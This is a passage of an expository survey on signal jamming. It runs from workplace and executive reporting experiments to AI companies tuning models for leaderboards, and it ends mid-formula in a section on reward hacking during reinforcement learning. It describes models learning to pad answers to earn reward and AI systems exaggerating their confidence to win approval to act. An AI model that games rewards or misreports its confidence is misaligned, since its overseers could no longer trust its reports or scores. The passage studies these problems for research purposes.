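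The experts cost money, and the checks may be imperfect. Prendergast and Topel study a company that checks supervisors' reports against its own rough impression of each worker. Suppose a supervisor sees a worker perform 20 points above expectations. Some of that is probably luck, so the company's impression is likely to be less favorable, and the supervisor reports perhaps 16 points to avoid a penalty. Poor performers get reports that are too kind for the same reason. The company can allow for this compression if it knows how strong it is, but favoritism then makes up a larger share of the differences between reports. The working paper version, Prendergast and Topel (1993), *Favoritism in Organizations*, warns that monitoring supervisors' decisions can turn the supervisors into "yes men."

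### Decision rules and false reports

Sometimes the signal is the agent's own estimate of its chances. A contractor might report a 70 percent chance of finishing a job on time, and a client might use that number to decide whether to approve the job. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies agents who benefit from approval and whom a scoring rule also rewards for accuracy once the outcome is known. The scoring rule alone would make honesty their best choice. One of the paper's applications is an AI system that reports how confident it is before getting permission to act.

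If a scoring rule penalizes the squared gap between an agent's report and its belief, and the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, every agent exaggerates by the same amount. The client can subtract this amount and recover what each agent believes, as when everyone has equal gaming ability. But the client wants to approve every job with a good enough chance of success and reject all the others, which a linear rule can't do. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever the client could separate the two groups perfectly, the best approval rule is nonlinear, and that such a rule makes some agents report falsely. Under the squared penalty, only a rule that ignores the report would keep every agent honest.

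The client can still make the right decisions by requiring a higher reported chance of success than it actually needs. Suppose it wants to approve jobs with at least a 60 percent chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the scale of the penalty. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points, because the penalty for that is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. If the client approves only reports of 80 percent or more, an agent who believes 55 percent would have to exaggerate by 25 points, so it reports honestly. An agent who believes 70 percent reports 80 and gets approval. The client approves exactly the jobs it would have approved if it knew what the agents believed, although agents who believe between 60 and 80 percent all falsely report 80.

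The client doesn't need a sudden cutoff. In this example, the chance of approval could rise from zero at a report of 70 percent to certainty at 80 percent. A more gradual rise would approve some of the wrong agents or turn away some of the right ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

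To set the right bar, the client must know how much a contractor values approval relative to accuracy. Investors in Fischer and Verrecchia's model lack this kind of information about managers. If approval is worth 0.09 to some contractors and 0.01 to others, the first group will clear a bar of 80 percent with a chance of success as low as 50 percent, while the second group will clear it only with a chance of at least 70 percent.

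## Evidence from laboratories and companies

In the theory of signal jamming, agents distort what they do and observers correct for it. These two claims can be tested separately. Evidence of distortion alone would also fit the explanation that managers succeed in fooling observers. Laboratory experiments can test both claims, because the experimenter knows each person's ability and can record what everyone does and believes. Researchers using company data can't see what a company would have invested if nobody had been judging it, or how much manipulation investors expected.

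### An experiment with wasteful effort

In *Career concerns incentives*, Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009) tested a simplified version of Holmstrom's model on 84 students in Bonn and London. The students played in groups of three managers and four employers and kept the same roles for 12 rounds. The instructions avoided words like "manager" and "wage" so as not to suggest how to behave.

In each round, every manager had an ability between 0 and 19, with each value equally likely, but didn't know what it was. The manager then chose an effort between 0 and 19. Effort cost the manager money and didn't benefit employers, who earned the manager's ability minus the wage. In half of the groups, employers saw only the sum of ability and effort before making wage offers. In the other half, they also saw ability.

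When employers can see ability, managers have no reason to make any effort. When ability is hidden, an extra unit of effort normally raises the wage by 1. The twelfth unit costs 0.91 and the thirteenth costs 1.10, so managers should stop at 12.

But the theory also allows every lower level of effort, because it doesn't determine what employers conclude from a signal that should be impossible. Suppose employers expect no effort, so the highest signal they expect is 19. Suppose also that they would take a signal of 20 to mean an ability of 5. A manager who adds one unit then gains 1 if their ability is 18 or less, but loses 14 if it is 19. The average gain is 0.25 and the cost is 0.26, so the manager makes no effort. If employers instead assume that impossibly high signals come from managers of ability 19 and impossibly low ones from managers of ability 0, the only equilibrium is an effort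 of 12.

Average effort was 6.96 when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible. It was higher with hidden ability in all 12 rounds. Managers chose zero effort 17 percent of the time when ability was hidden and 40 percent when it was visible.

Employers also corrected for this effort. After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked employers in the hidden-ability groups what ability they would expect for each possible signal, and the average answers were close to the managers' true abilities. When employers saw only the sum of ability and effort, they offered about 0.4 more for each extra point, whichever it came from. When they could see ability, they offered 0.58 more for each point of ability and almost nothing for effort.

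When ability was hidden, offers rose by less than half a point for each point of the signal, although the theory predicts a full point. One reason may be that employers didn't expect all managers to make the same effort. Half of the employers said afterward that they thought managers' choices had been very different. Like differences in gaming ability, this gives observers a reason to put less weight on the signal. Given employers' offers, the most profitable effort for managers was only 5.

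Employers were right on average but still lost money on some hires because they had to compete for managers. Managers took the highest offer 97 percent of the time, so the employer who most overestimated a manager usually hired them, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Of the accepted offers, 77 percent lost money in the first six rounds and 36 percent in the last six. An employer who judges ability correctly on average will still overpay about half the time, so only the early discounts were clearly too small.

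Some of this improvement may have been luck. Every group had the same sequence of manager abilities, and employers whose offers rise too slowly with the signal tend to overpay weak managers. If the early managers happened to be weak, employers would have lost money more often in the early rounds than in later ones even if they learned nothing.

Managers did not bear the cost of the wasted effort, contrary to the model's prediction. Employers overpaid them when ability was hidden, so they earned an average of 10.77 per round, compared with 9.89 when ability was visible. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that observers pay for part of the waste while they are still learning how much to discount.

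### Effort that had no purpose

Managers who had nothing to gain from effort still chose 4.17 on average, well above zero. Koch and colleagues attribute this to mistakes. Nobody could choose less than zero, so every mistake raised the average. The mistakes also did managers little harm. Those who made useless effort still earned 8.31 on average in that round, and they lost money in only 11 of 129 cases. By contrast, employers who offered more than a manager's visible ability lost an average of 16.39, and most of them soon stopped.

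Managers learned too, but slowly. Their average effort fell to about 3 by the end. Six of the 18 kept their effort close to zero throughout, while the other 12 cut theirs from about 9 to about 5.

We therefore can't attribute all of the 6.96 in the hidden-ability groups to signal jamming, since some of those managers were probably confused too. The gap of 2.8 between the two averages is a better measure, though still a rough one, because managers can err in either direction when the best choice isn't zero. The gap is good evidence that hiding ability creates an incentive to manipulate. It lasted into the later rounds, when employers were roughly breaking even, so it is also the most direct evidence that manipulation continues when observers correct for it.

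### An experiment in which effort was useful

An earlier experiment with the same range of abilities and the same costs of effort had the opposite result. *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (Irlenbusch and Sliwka 2003; journal version 2006) reports an experiment with 112 students at the University of Erfurt. In the first period, managers' effort averaged 3.54 when their ability was hidden and 5.60 when employers would later see it. The theory predicted 12 and zero, respectively.

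In the Erfurt experiment, managers' effort added to the employer's profit. Each round had two periods, and in each period the employer paid the wage before the manager decided how hard to work. Managers could therefore repay a generous wage with hard work, and many did. Each extra unit of pay was associated with an increase in effort of about 0.2. Managers worked even in the second period, when there was no later wage to influence.

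Irlenbusch and Sliwka concluded that transparency about managers' ability strengthens career concerns. When ability was visible, each unit of first-period effort raised the second-period wage by about 0.3, although selfish managers would never work in the second period. Employers who know that some managers work hard even when they gain nothing by it will look for willingness to work as well as ability. Visible ability helps them judge that willingness, because they can tell how much of the output came from effort. When ability is hidden, a hard-working manager may just look talented, and a lazy one may look unlucky.

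Koch and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response. They made effort worthless to employers and had employers pay only once, after the effort, so neither side had a favor to return. Workers then put in more effort when their ability was hidden, as Holmstrom's model predicts. This design makes the experiment the better guide to pure manipulation, such as polishing a résumé, while the Erfurt experiment is closer to an ordinary job, where employers care about diligence and can reward it.

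It is unclear why, with ability hidden, the Erfurt managers made only about half as much effort as those in Bonn and London, although they had an additional reason to work. Koch and colleagues suggest that the Erfurt groups may have settled on one of the low-effort equilibria. Irlenbusch and Sliwka also lost the results of three groups to computer faults and had to fill some places with people who already knew the strategic background.

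### Investors in the laboratory

Experiments on financial reporting give less support to the idea that observers correct accurately for manipulation. In *Signal jamming models of fraudulent misreporting and economic prospects* (Kluger and Slezak, 2018), managers reported results to investors, who then bid for shares, in booms, busts and ordinary times. In equilibrium, every manager exaggerates by the same fixed amount, up to the highest possible report, so investors can correct every report except the highest.

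The participants departed from this in four ways:

- Managers exaggerated only some of the time, and investors corrected only some of the time.
- Managers exaggerated more often, and by more, when their results were poor.
- Investors adjusted low reports by less than high ones.
- Investors corrected fairly high reports more in booms than in busts, although managers' reporting strategies were the same in both.

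The managers distorted their reports, but investors' corrections didn't match the distortion. Investors discounted low reports the least, even though a poor result may still look fairly poor after a manager has inflated it. They seem to have assumed that nobody would fake a bad result.

Other experiments also found trusting observers. In Shields's *Do Analysts Tell the Truth?* (2010), participants played both analysts and shareholders. A substantial proportion behaved as if they weren't skeptical even when analysts had a conflict of interest, although playing the analyst had given them ample opportunity to see why one might exaggerate.

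Experience doesn't always bring behavior closer to the theory. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private aims competed to influence a receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on. Their experiment was closer to cheap talk than to signal jamming, and it posed a harder problem than the one Koch and colleagues gave their employers, who knew exactly what managers wanted and saw a worker's true ability each time they hired one. Investors in real companies rarely get such clear feedback.

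### What pay and surveys reveal

In 1992, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy published one of the few tests of career concerns outside the laboratory. As *Deceiving Two Masters* (2019) explains, they argued that a company should consider a manager's incentives as a whole. A manager who already works hard to impress future employers needs only a weak incentive in the contract. Career concerns fade as retirement approaches, so the link between pay and performance should become stronger. Gibbons and Murphy found this pattern in the pay of American chief executives.

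The finding suggests that companies take managers' concern for their reputations into account when setting pay, but it doesn't show whether managers work too much or too little, or whether other employers discount their results. Companies might also have other reasons to tie an older executive's pay more closely to performance.

Executives say they distort their decisions. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 of them for a 2005 study. According to *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023), about 90 percent reported pressure to meet short-term profit targets, and almost half would rather turn down a worthwhile project than miss the analysts' forecast. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) cites the same survey as finding that 78 percent would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets.

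Executives have little reason to exaggerate their own bad decisions, which makes these admissions striking. But they may have had small sacrifices in mind, and some may blame the stock market for choices they would have made anyway. The survey also can't separate signal jamming from deception, because an executive who expects to fool investors and one who only fears looking worse than other companies could give the same answer.

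In a later survey of 169 chief financial officers, also cited in *Deceiving Two Masters*, 80.4 percent believed that senior managers misrepresent earnings to avoid harm to their careers. Such manipulation is therefore widely known, at least among people who prepare accounts.

### Executives whose shares are about to vest

In Stein's model, managers give up more investment the more stock they will soon sell. Edmans and colleagues tested this with American chief executives, who receive much of their pay in shares and options that they can't sell or exercise until they vest. Executives tend to sell some of their shares once they can.

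Edmans and colleagues used the amount of stock due to vest in each quarter, rather than the amount executives sold. Companies usually set the vesting amount several years earlier, when they grant the shares, so it is unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects. Comparing executives by how much they sold would be misleading, because an executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment.

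When the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, stock sales that quarter were $140,000 higher, or 16 percent of the average. Growth in research and capital spending was also lower, by 0.2 percent of the company's assets a year, which is 11 percent of its average investment rate.

The timing of the sales fits the theory well. When more shares were vesting, companies were more likely to announce that earnings would beat expectations, but no more likely to announce that they would fall short. Executives' sales were concentrated just after the good news. These announcements come before the quarter's accounts, so investors may hear about the higher earnings before they can see the cut in spending. Edmans and colleagues found cuts in types of investment that companies report separately, such as buildings and equipment. Managers in Stein's model would normally leave these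 alone because investors would see the cuts, but a cut only has to stay hidden until the executive has sold.

Two other explanations could account for the cuts. Boards might arrange for shares to vest when they expect fewer good projects. They would have to predict years in advance which quarter that would be, and the results held when Edmans and colleagues counted only grants made at least two years earlier. Executives might also normally invest too much, and concern for the share price might lead them to cut waste. If so, they would probably save money elsewhere too, but Edmans and colleagues found no change in operating costs relative to sales. This evidence is indirect, since an executive could cut bad research projects without improving anything else. Edmans (2019) points out in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even proof that incentives cause a cut would not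 show that the cut reduces long-term value.

The study is strong evidence that executives change real decisions when they are about to sell. It is much weaker evidence about whether investors were fooled. Analysts raised their earnings forecasts in quarters when more shares vested, but they were forecasting reported earnings, which even an analyst who knew all about the cuts should have expected to rise. To find out whether analysts were fooled, we would need their estimates of the company's lasting earnings.

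### Research spending near earnings targets

Companies seem to adjust their results to meet analysts' forecasts. In one of Terry's samples, of American companies from 2003 to 2018, earnings were about 1.8 times as likely to land just above the forecast as just below it. If companies didn't influence which side they landed on, the two outcomes should be about equally common.

Terry compared companies that just met the forecast with companies that just missed it. Research spending, based on about 11,000 yearly observations, grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met it. Growth in their number of new patents over the next four years was also 23 percent lower, which suggests that they did less research and did not just record it elsewhere in the accounts. Their spending on sales, administration and other general costs grew 3.5 percentage points less, while spending on buildings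 and equipment showed no clear difference.

Accounting rules help explain this pattern. Research and general costs reduce profits immediately, but companies spread the cost of a building over many years, so a manager who needs higher earnings this year gains little by canceling one. Stein's point about visibility also predicts that managers will spare buildings, but it explains cuts to general costs better than cuts to research, which usually has its own line in the accounts.

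Managers had good reason to care about the forecast. At companies that just met it, top executives' pay was 3.6 percent higher, and those executives were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, when the average chance of leaving was 12.3 percent. Share returns around the announcement were also higher.

Terry warns that none of these comparisons shows the effect of meeting a target, because the two groups of companies aren't otherwise alike. A company with a strong business can more easily make a last-minute cut, so strong companies will be more common just above the target. That could also justify the share price reaction. If investors know that most companies can find an extra cent when they need one, they can infer that a company that misses by a cent had nothing left to cut. But the reaction is equally consistent with investors simply being impressed by a company that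 meets its target.

The basic signal-jamming model doesn't predict this bunching, since every company in it adds the same amount. Bunching occurs when companies just short of a target manipulate more than others. Investors can then correctly estimate the average amount of manipulation and still be unable to tell which companies manipulated.

To explain why the pressure exists, Terry built a model in which managers like research for its prestige and spend too much on it. Boards respond by penalizing them for missing forecasts. Analysts know about managers' incentives and forecast correctly, yet managers still cut research, much as in signal jamming. Terry estimates that the pressure raises the average company's value by slightly more than 1 percent but reduces social welfare by about as much, because other companies also benefit from research. It also lowers annual economic growth by about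 0.05 percentage points.

These estimates depend on why the pressure exists. Terry uses the amount of bunching to estimate how much managers overspend, assuming that boards set the penalties to stop them. If the stock market creates the pressure instead, as in Stein's model, the same bunching could occur without any benefit to the company.

Pressure to meet targets may also affect how well a company does its research. In *Innovation under pressure*, Kronlund and Tseng studied companies that could reach a target for earnings per share by buying back their own stock. New patents at these companies later received more citations and were more valuable. The gains were concentrated in companies that already innovated efficiently and that reorganized their research without cutting it. Some pressure therefore seems to improve research, although buying back stock is a different way of meeting a target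 from the cuts that Terry studied.

### When a cut is good news

Research cuts might even give investors accurate information. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022; working paper revised June 2026) considers a company whose share price has fallen for reasons investors don't fully understand. The manager knows whether the damage is temporary, but investors won't take the manager's word for it. A sound company can cut research to report higher earnings than a company in real trouble, which the same cut would harm more. Investors can then correctly infer from the higher earnings that the company is sound. This is close to signalling, except that investors see only total earnings and not the cut itself.

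To test this, Aghamolla and colleagues used a scandal that began in September 2003, when American regulators started investigating mutual funds for illegal trading. Investors withdrew money from 25 groups of funds, which had to sell shares to repay them. The sales pushed down the share prices of companies that were not involved in the scandal.

The sample covers 81,574 company-quarters from 2000 to 2006. In an average quarter, 11.2 percent of companies both cut research and met or beat the forecast by no more than a cent. This was 24.9 percentage points more likely among companies in which the implicated funds held larger stakes. When these companies did both, their shares returned 0.9 percent more in the three days around the announcement, after allowing for the size of the earnings surprise. Other companies that did the same saw no such benefit.

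The sound companies also seem to have treated the cut as temporary. They spent less on research than comparison companies for two quarters, then gradually caught up and overtook them. Insiders at these companies bought more shares during the quarter of the cut, which suggests they knew the price was too low.

The effects are surprisingly large. A one-standard-deviation increase in the implicated funds' stake, which was less than 1 percent of a company's shares, was associated with a 16.4 percentage point rise in the chance that the company met the forecast by cutting research. Such stakes could still equal several days' trading volume, so forced sales could move the price, but it is hard to see why so many managers would respond.

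Aghamolla and colleagues acknowledge that signal-jamming models share two of their own model's predictions: managers cut more when investors are less certain about the company's prospects, and less when earnings are an unreliable guide to those prospects. Both patterns appeared in the data, but neither is evidence for one explanation over the other.

They argue that two other predictions require private information. Sound companies should cut research more than troubled ones, and companies with very good earnings shouldn't need to cut it at all. Consistent with the second prediction, companies in which the implicated funds held larger stakes did not cut research to beat the forecast by more than three cents. But a manager who only wants to reach a target would also stop cutting once the company had passed it. The evidence that sound companies cut more is harder to explain with Stein's model,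 in which managers know no more than investors about lasting earnings.

### Whether investors were fooled

Share price movements after the cuts could help separate these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts for the average company that cuts investment to raise its earnings.

| What investors do | Share price after the earnings report | Later returns |
|---|---|---|
| Take the earnings at face value | Too high | Below normal |
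| Expect the cut and subtract the right amount | About right | Normal |
| Correctly infer that the company is sound | Higher, and about right | Normal |

The results so far don't fit any row neatly. Aghamolla and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang, which found that cuts made out of concern for the share price led to only modest long-run losses in value. After the fund scandal, by contrast, companies that met forecasts by cutting research had better returns than the comparison companies for about two years. If investors had fully understood the good news, the price should have risen at once, so they seem to have been too skeptical rather than fooled.

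However, the comparison companies had all missed their forecasts. Companies that meet a forecast may do better later because their business is better, whether or not they cut research. A comparison with companies that met their forecasts without cutting research would have been more informative about the cuts.

Poor later returns wouldn't prove that investors are naive, either. If companies differ in gaming ability, even investors who are right on average will overvalue those that cut most, and those companies will later disappoint them. There is some evidence that real investors face this problem. *Deceiving Two Masters* cites a 2018 study by Ferri and colleagues, which found that the share price response to earnings depends on how much the public knows about managers' pay. Investors would not use that information if they took earnings at face value or already knew each manager's incentives.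 Real investors seem to know that managers have reasons to inflate earnings, but have to guess how strong those reasons are at any particular company.

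## AI developers who tune models to benchmarks

AI companies also compete on results that others use to judge them. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, such as answering exam questions or fixing bugs in computer programs, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Companies can raise a score through post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Some post-training makes the model better in general, but some only prepares it for a particular benchmark, for example by drilling it on questions in the same format.

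In signal-jamming terms, the company is the agent, the model's general quality is the type, the score is the signal, and tuning for the benchmark is the manipulation. The observers are the customers, investors and journalists who read the leaderboard.

Benchmark tuning fits Holmstrom's account only loosely. Much of the reward depends on a model's rank, so it rises in steps. Companies know far more about their models than Holmstrom's managers know about their own talent. Tuning can also be partly useful, since a model drilled on programming tasks may get better at programming. And readers can't easily work out how much tuning to expect, because they don't know what tuning costs each company or how much the company gains from a higher rank.

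### Competing for rank

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this competition as a game. Each company has a model of fixed quality, decides how much to tune it, and earns a reward that depends only on its rank. The companies know the quality of each other's models, but the leaderboard's organizer doesn't. Tuning has diminishing returns, and catching up with a stronger model never gets easier at higher scores. Nobody in the game discounts the scores to allow for tuning.

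Chen and colleagues prove that if the companies settle on fixed amounts of tuning, the ranking is correct and nobody tunes. The company in last place gains nothing from tuning, so it stops. The company above it then has no need to defend its rank, so it stops too, and so on up to the top. But once everyone has stopped, a company just behind a rival may be able to overtake it for less than the higher rank is worth, in which case there is no stable outcome. They argue that this is generally true of current leaderboards.

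Suppose company A's model would score 84 without tuning and company B's would score 80. Each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. B can take first place for just over $4 million. A responds, and they keep overtaking each other until the score reaches 90, where B would have to spend more than $10 million to win. B then stops tuning, so A has no reason to tune either, and once A stops, B can overtake it again.

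This example does have an equilibrium if the companies make their tuning unpredictable. Together they spend $6 million on average, and the weaker model comes first 42 percent of the time, whereas a stable ranking would be correct. Readers who understand this still can't correct the ranking, because they don't know which company tuned more this time.

The problem is worst where models have similar scores and one rank is worth much more than the next, as when only the top model gets attention. It may be milder if companies care about their win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that their model wins, because a slightly better model then wins slightly more often and the reward doesn't jump. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, prove that a stable outcome exists in this case if the returns to investment diminish strongly enough.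 However, investment in their analysis improves real abilities, so the result doesn't directly cover manipulation. They also find that the gaps between leading models have narrowed, which would make overtaking easier where rank still matters.

### Tuning every model before the test

Under a remedy called tune-before-test, the benchmark organizer trains every model on the same task data before testing it. Models that weren't already tuned to the task catch up with those that were, and further tuning then adds little to any model's score. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough of this shared tuning produces a stable outcome in which the ranking is correct and no company tunes any further.

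The case study uses five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model and treats the larger models as better. The benchmark, Winogrande, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without common tuning, a developer would need only 18 more training steps to change the order. After 3,000 common steps, it would need at least 384,668 more. At eight examples per step, that is an increase from 144 examples to about 3.1 million. The larger figure is extrapolated far beyond the measured data, from curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for a few extra steps to be enough to change the order.

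Tune-before-test works by making gaming more expensive, even if readers don't discount the scores. If readers took 5 points off both scores in the example above, the models would have 79 and 75, and the weaker model's developer could still overtake for just over $4 million. Suppose instead that common tuning brings the models to 90 and 87, and each further point costs $4 million. Overtaking now costs about $12 million, which is more than first place is worth, so neither company tunes. Higher costs only reduced manipulation in the one-period model, but here they can stop it completely, because a company gains nothing from extra points unless it overtakes a competitor.

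The method requires the organizer to pay for the training, and companies that keep their models on their own servers would have to cooperate. The test also partly measures how well a model learns from the common data, which may not be what readers want to know.

Combining many tests can also make a leaderboard harder to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a leaderboard as an election, with datasets as the voters and models as the candidates. It calculates the fewest datasets a developer would have to train a model on to move it into first place.

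### Tests that companies can't predict

Even if tuning really improves a model, companies may neglect whatever the benchmark leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. It proves that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee that companies will build the model that is best for society.

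Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its tasks private and scores each model on one of them, chosen at random. The company then prepares for every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. But a company that correctly guesses that the test covers only four skills will train for those four. The evaluator therefore benefits if companies overestimate how much it knows.

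A score based on one task depends heavily on luck. Using ten tasks cuts the variance to about a tenth, but companies also learn ten times as much about the test in each round. Truong and colleagues simulated this over 200 rounds, with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator at first tested only four. As the company learned what the evaluator tested, its training became narrower. When the evaluator kept adding tasks for the neglected skills, the loss grew at first and then shrank. Revealing many tasks and updating them slowly was the worst combination, and they say many benchmarks do this by default. The simulated company responds exactly as the theory assumes, so the results don't show how real companies would behave.

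Private tests are also hard to keep private. To test a model on a company's servers, the evaluator has to send it the questions, which the company can record. And outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes or favoritism. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes a compromise: hide the questions, but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American college admissions test.

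### What companies have done

The best-documented cases involve Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google over three months, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

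To measure the benefit of testing several versions and publishing the best, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, which suggests that chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical versions would then score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their figures conflict. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

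A reader who knew how many versions each company had tested could subtract 22 points from the score of a company that tested 27 and nothing from the score of a company that tested one. But companies didn't have to disclose these numbers, so readers faced the same problem as observers who don't know each agent's gaming ability.

Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. On a set of 500 Arena questions, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a rival, while the copy trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The second copy scored slightly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 65.9 percent against 66.5. The Arena data therefore raised the Arena result without improving general knowledge, though it may have made the model better at the kind of conversation that Arena users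 want.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it cited a score of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which was not the version the public could download (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the leaderboard's comparisons, which contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference," and announced a change in its policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put the public version in 32nd place.

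heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model experimental. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit," as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. Readers who took the score of 1417 to describe the public model were misled, so this was at least partly ordinary deception and not signal jamming. It also shows that a company can manipulate its score without distorting its product, if it tunes one version for the test and releases another.

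Scores can also be inflated without deliberate tuning. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real faults in open-source software, and the faults and their solutions are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or solutions, so they must have seen them in training. That doesn't show that any company intended this, but the effect on readers is similar because they can't tell how much of each model's score comes from material it had already seen.

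OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that wasn't in the instructions. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the solutions would struggle to score much above 84 percent. The top score was already 80.9 percent. Close to that limit, a higher score may reflect what a model has seen more than how well it programs. Discounting the scores can't fix this, and OpenAI in effect cut the signal weight to zero.

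OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best score on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. But OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

### Correcting for length and style

Some leaderboards do discount their scores for expected manipulation. People who compare two answers tend to prefer the longer and more elaborately formatted one, so a company can win votes by making its model wordier. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains a correction that Chatbot Arena's organizers introduced in August 2024. The usual method estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. The corrected method also estimates how much voters favor longer answers and those with more headings, lists and bold text, and removes these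 effects from the models' strengths.

The correction depends on the relative difference in length between the two answers, so 40 words against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would beat an otherwise equal answer about 56 percent of the time. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

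Unlike most manipulation in signal-jamming models, answer length is visible. The organizers can measure it in every answer and subtract more from a wordier model's score, so a company that shortens its answers has less subtracted. If the correction were exact and companies cared only about the corrected ranking, they would have no reason to pad their answers. If half of a company's reward still came from the uncorrected ranking, about half of the incentive to pad would remain, as with an audit that reveals manipulation half the time.

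The correction isn't exact, though. LMSYS warns that longer answers may also be better, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step, so the correction may remove credit that a model earned by being helpful. It also covers only the features that the organizers chose to measure, so companies can still gain from other features.

Tone turned out to be one of these. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that recent models on the leaderboard seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. When the organizers corrected for tone and emoji as well, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 model fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji made almost no difference once the correction accounted for tone and formatting. Other organizers have adopted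 similar methods. The leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

No study seems to have settled whether such corrections made later models less wordy or ornamented. The experimental Llama 4 model gave long, decorated answers eight months after the first correction, so the correction didn't stop every company, though the answers might have been even longer without it. The coefficient on length was slightly lower in 2025, at 0.238, but it measures voters' preference for long answers rather than the length of the answers, and the two analyses corrected for different features. A better test would track the length of answers to the same questions before and after August 2024, and compare companies that compete for votes on the leaderboard with companies that don't.

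## How a discount does or does not reach a model in training

Leaderboards score finished models, but developers also score a model's answers during training, and those scores shape how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model answers a set of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the model. The reward model is usually a separate program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Each adjustment is small, but over many rounds the kinds of answer that earn more reward become more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the model can learn to earn high scores without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking.

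### A padded answer and a plain one

Suppose a reward model gives 8 points to an answer padded with needless summaries and 6 to a plain answer that is just as useful. The developer knows that padding adds 2 points. If every answer the model writes is padded, the developer sees an average score of 8, subtracts 2 and correctly concludes that the answers are worth 6. The model still pads because it was trained on the original scores.

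Suppose the developer builds the discount into training. Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves 6 for the padded answer and 4 for the plain one. Padding still earns 2 points more, so the model still learns to pad. Subtracting 2 only from the padded answer leaves both answers at 6, so training no longer favors padding.

This doesn't depend on how often the model already pads. If p is the share of padded answers, the average reward is 6 + 2p. The common discount lowers this to 4 + 2p, so raising p by 0.1 still adds 0.2. With the targeted discount, the average is 6 for any p.

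### Why a constant drops out

A real model can write an enormous number of different answers, but a constant drops out in the same way. Many training methods follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the average reward fastest:

policy gradient = E[R × ∇log π]

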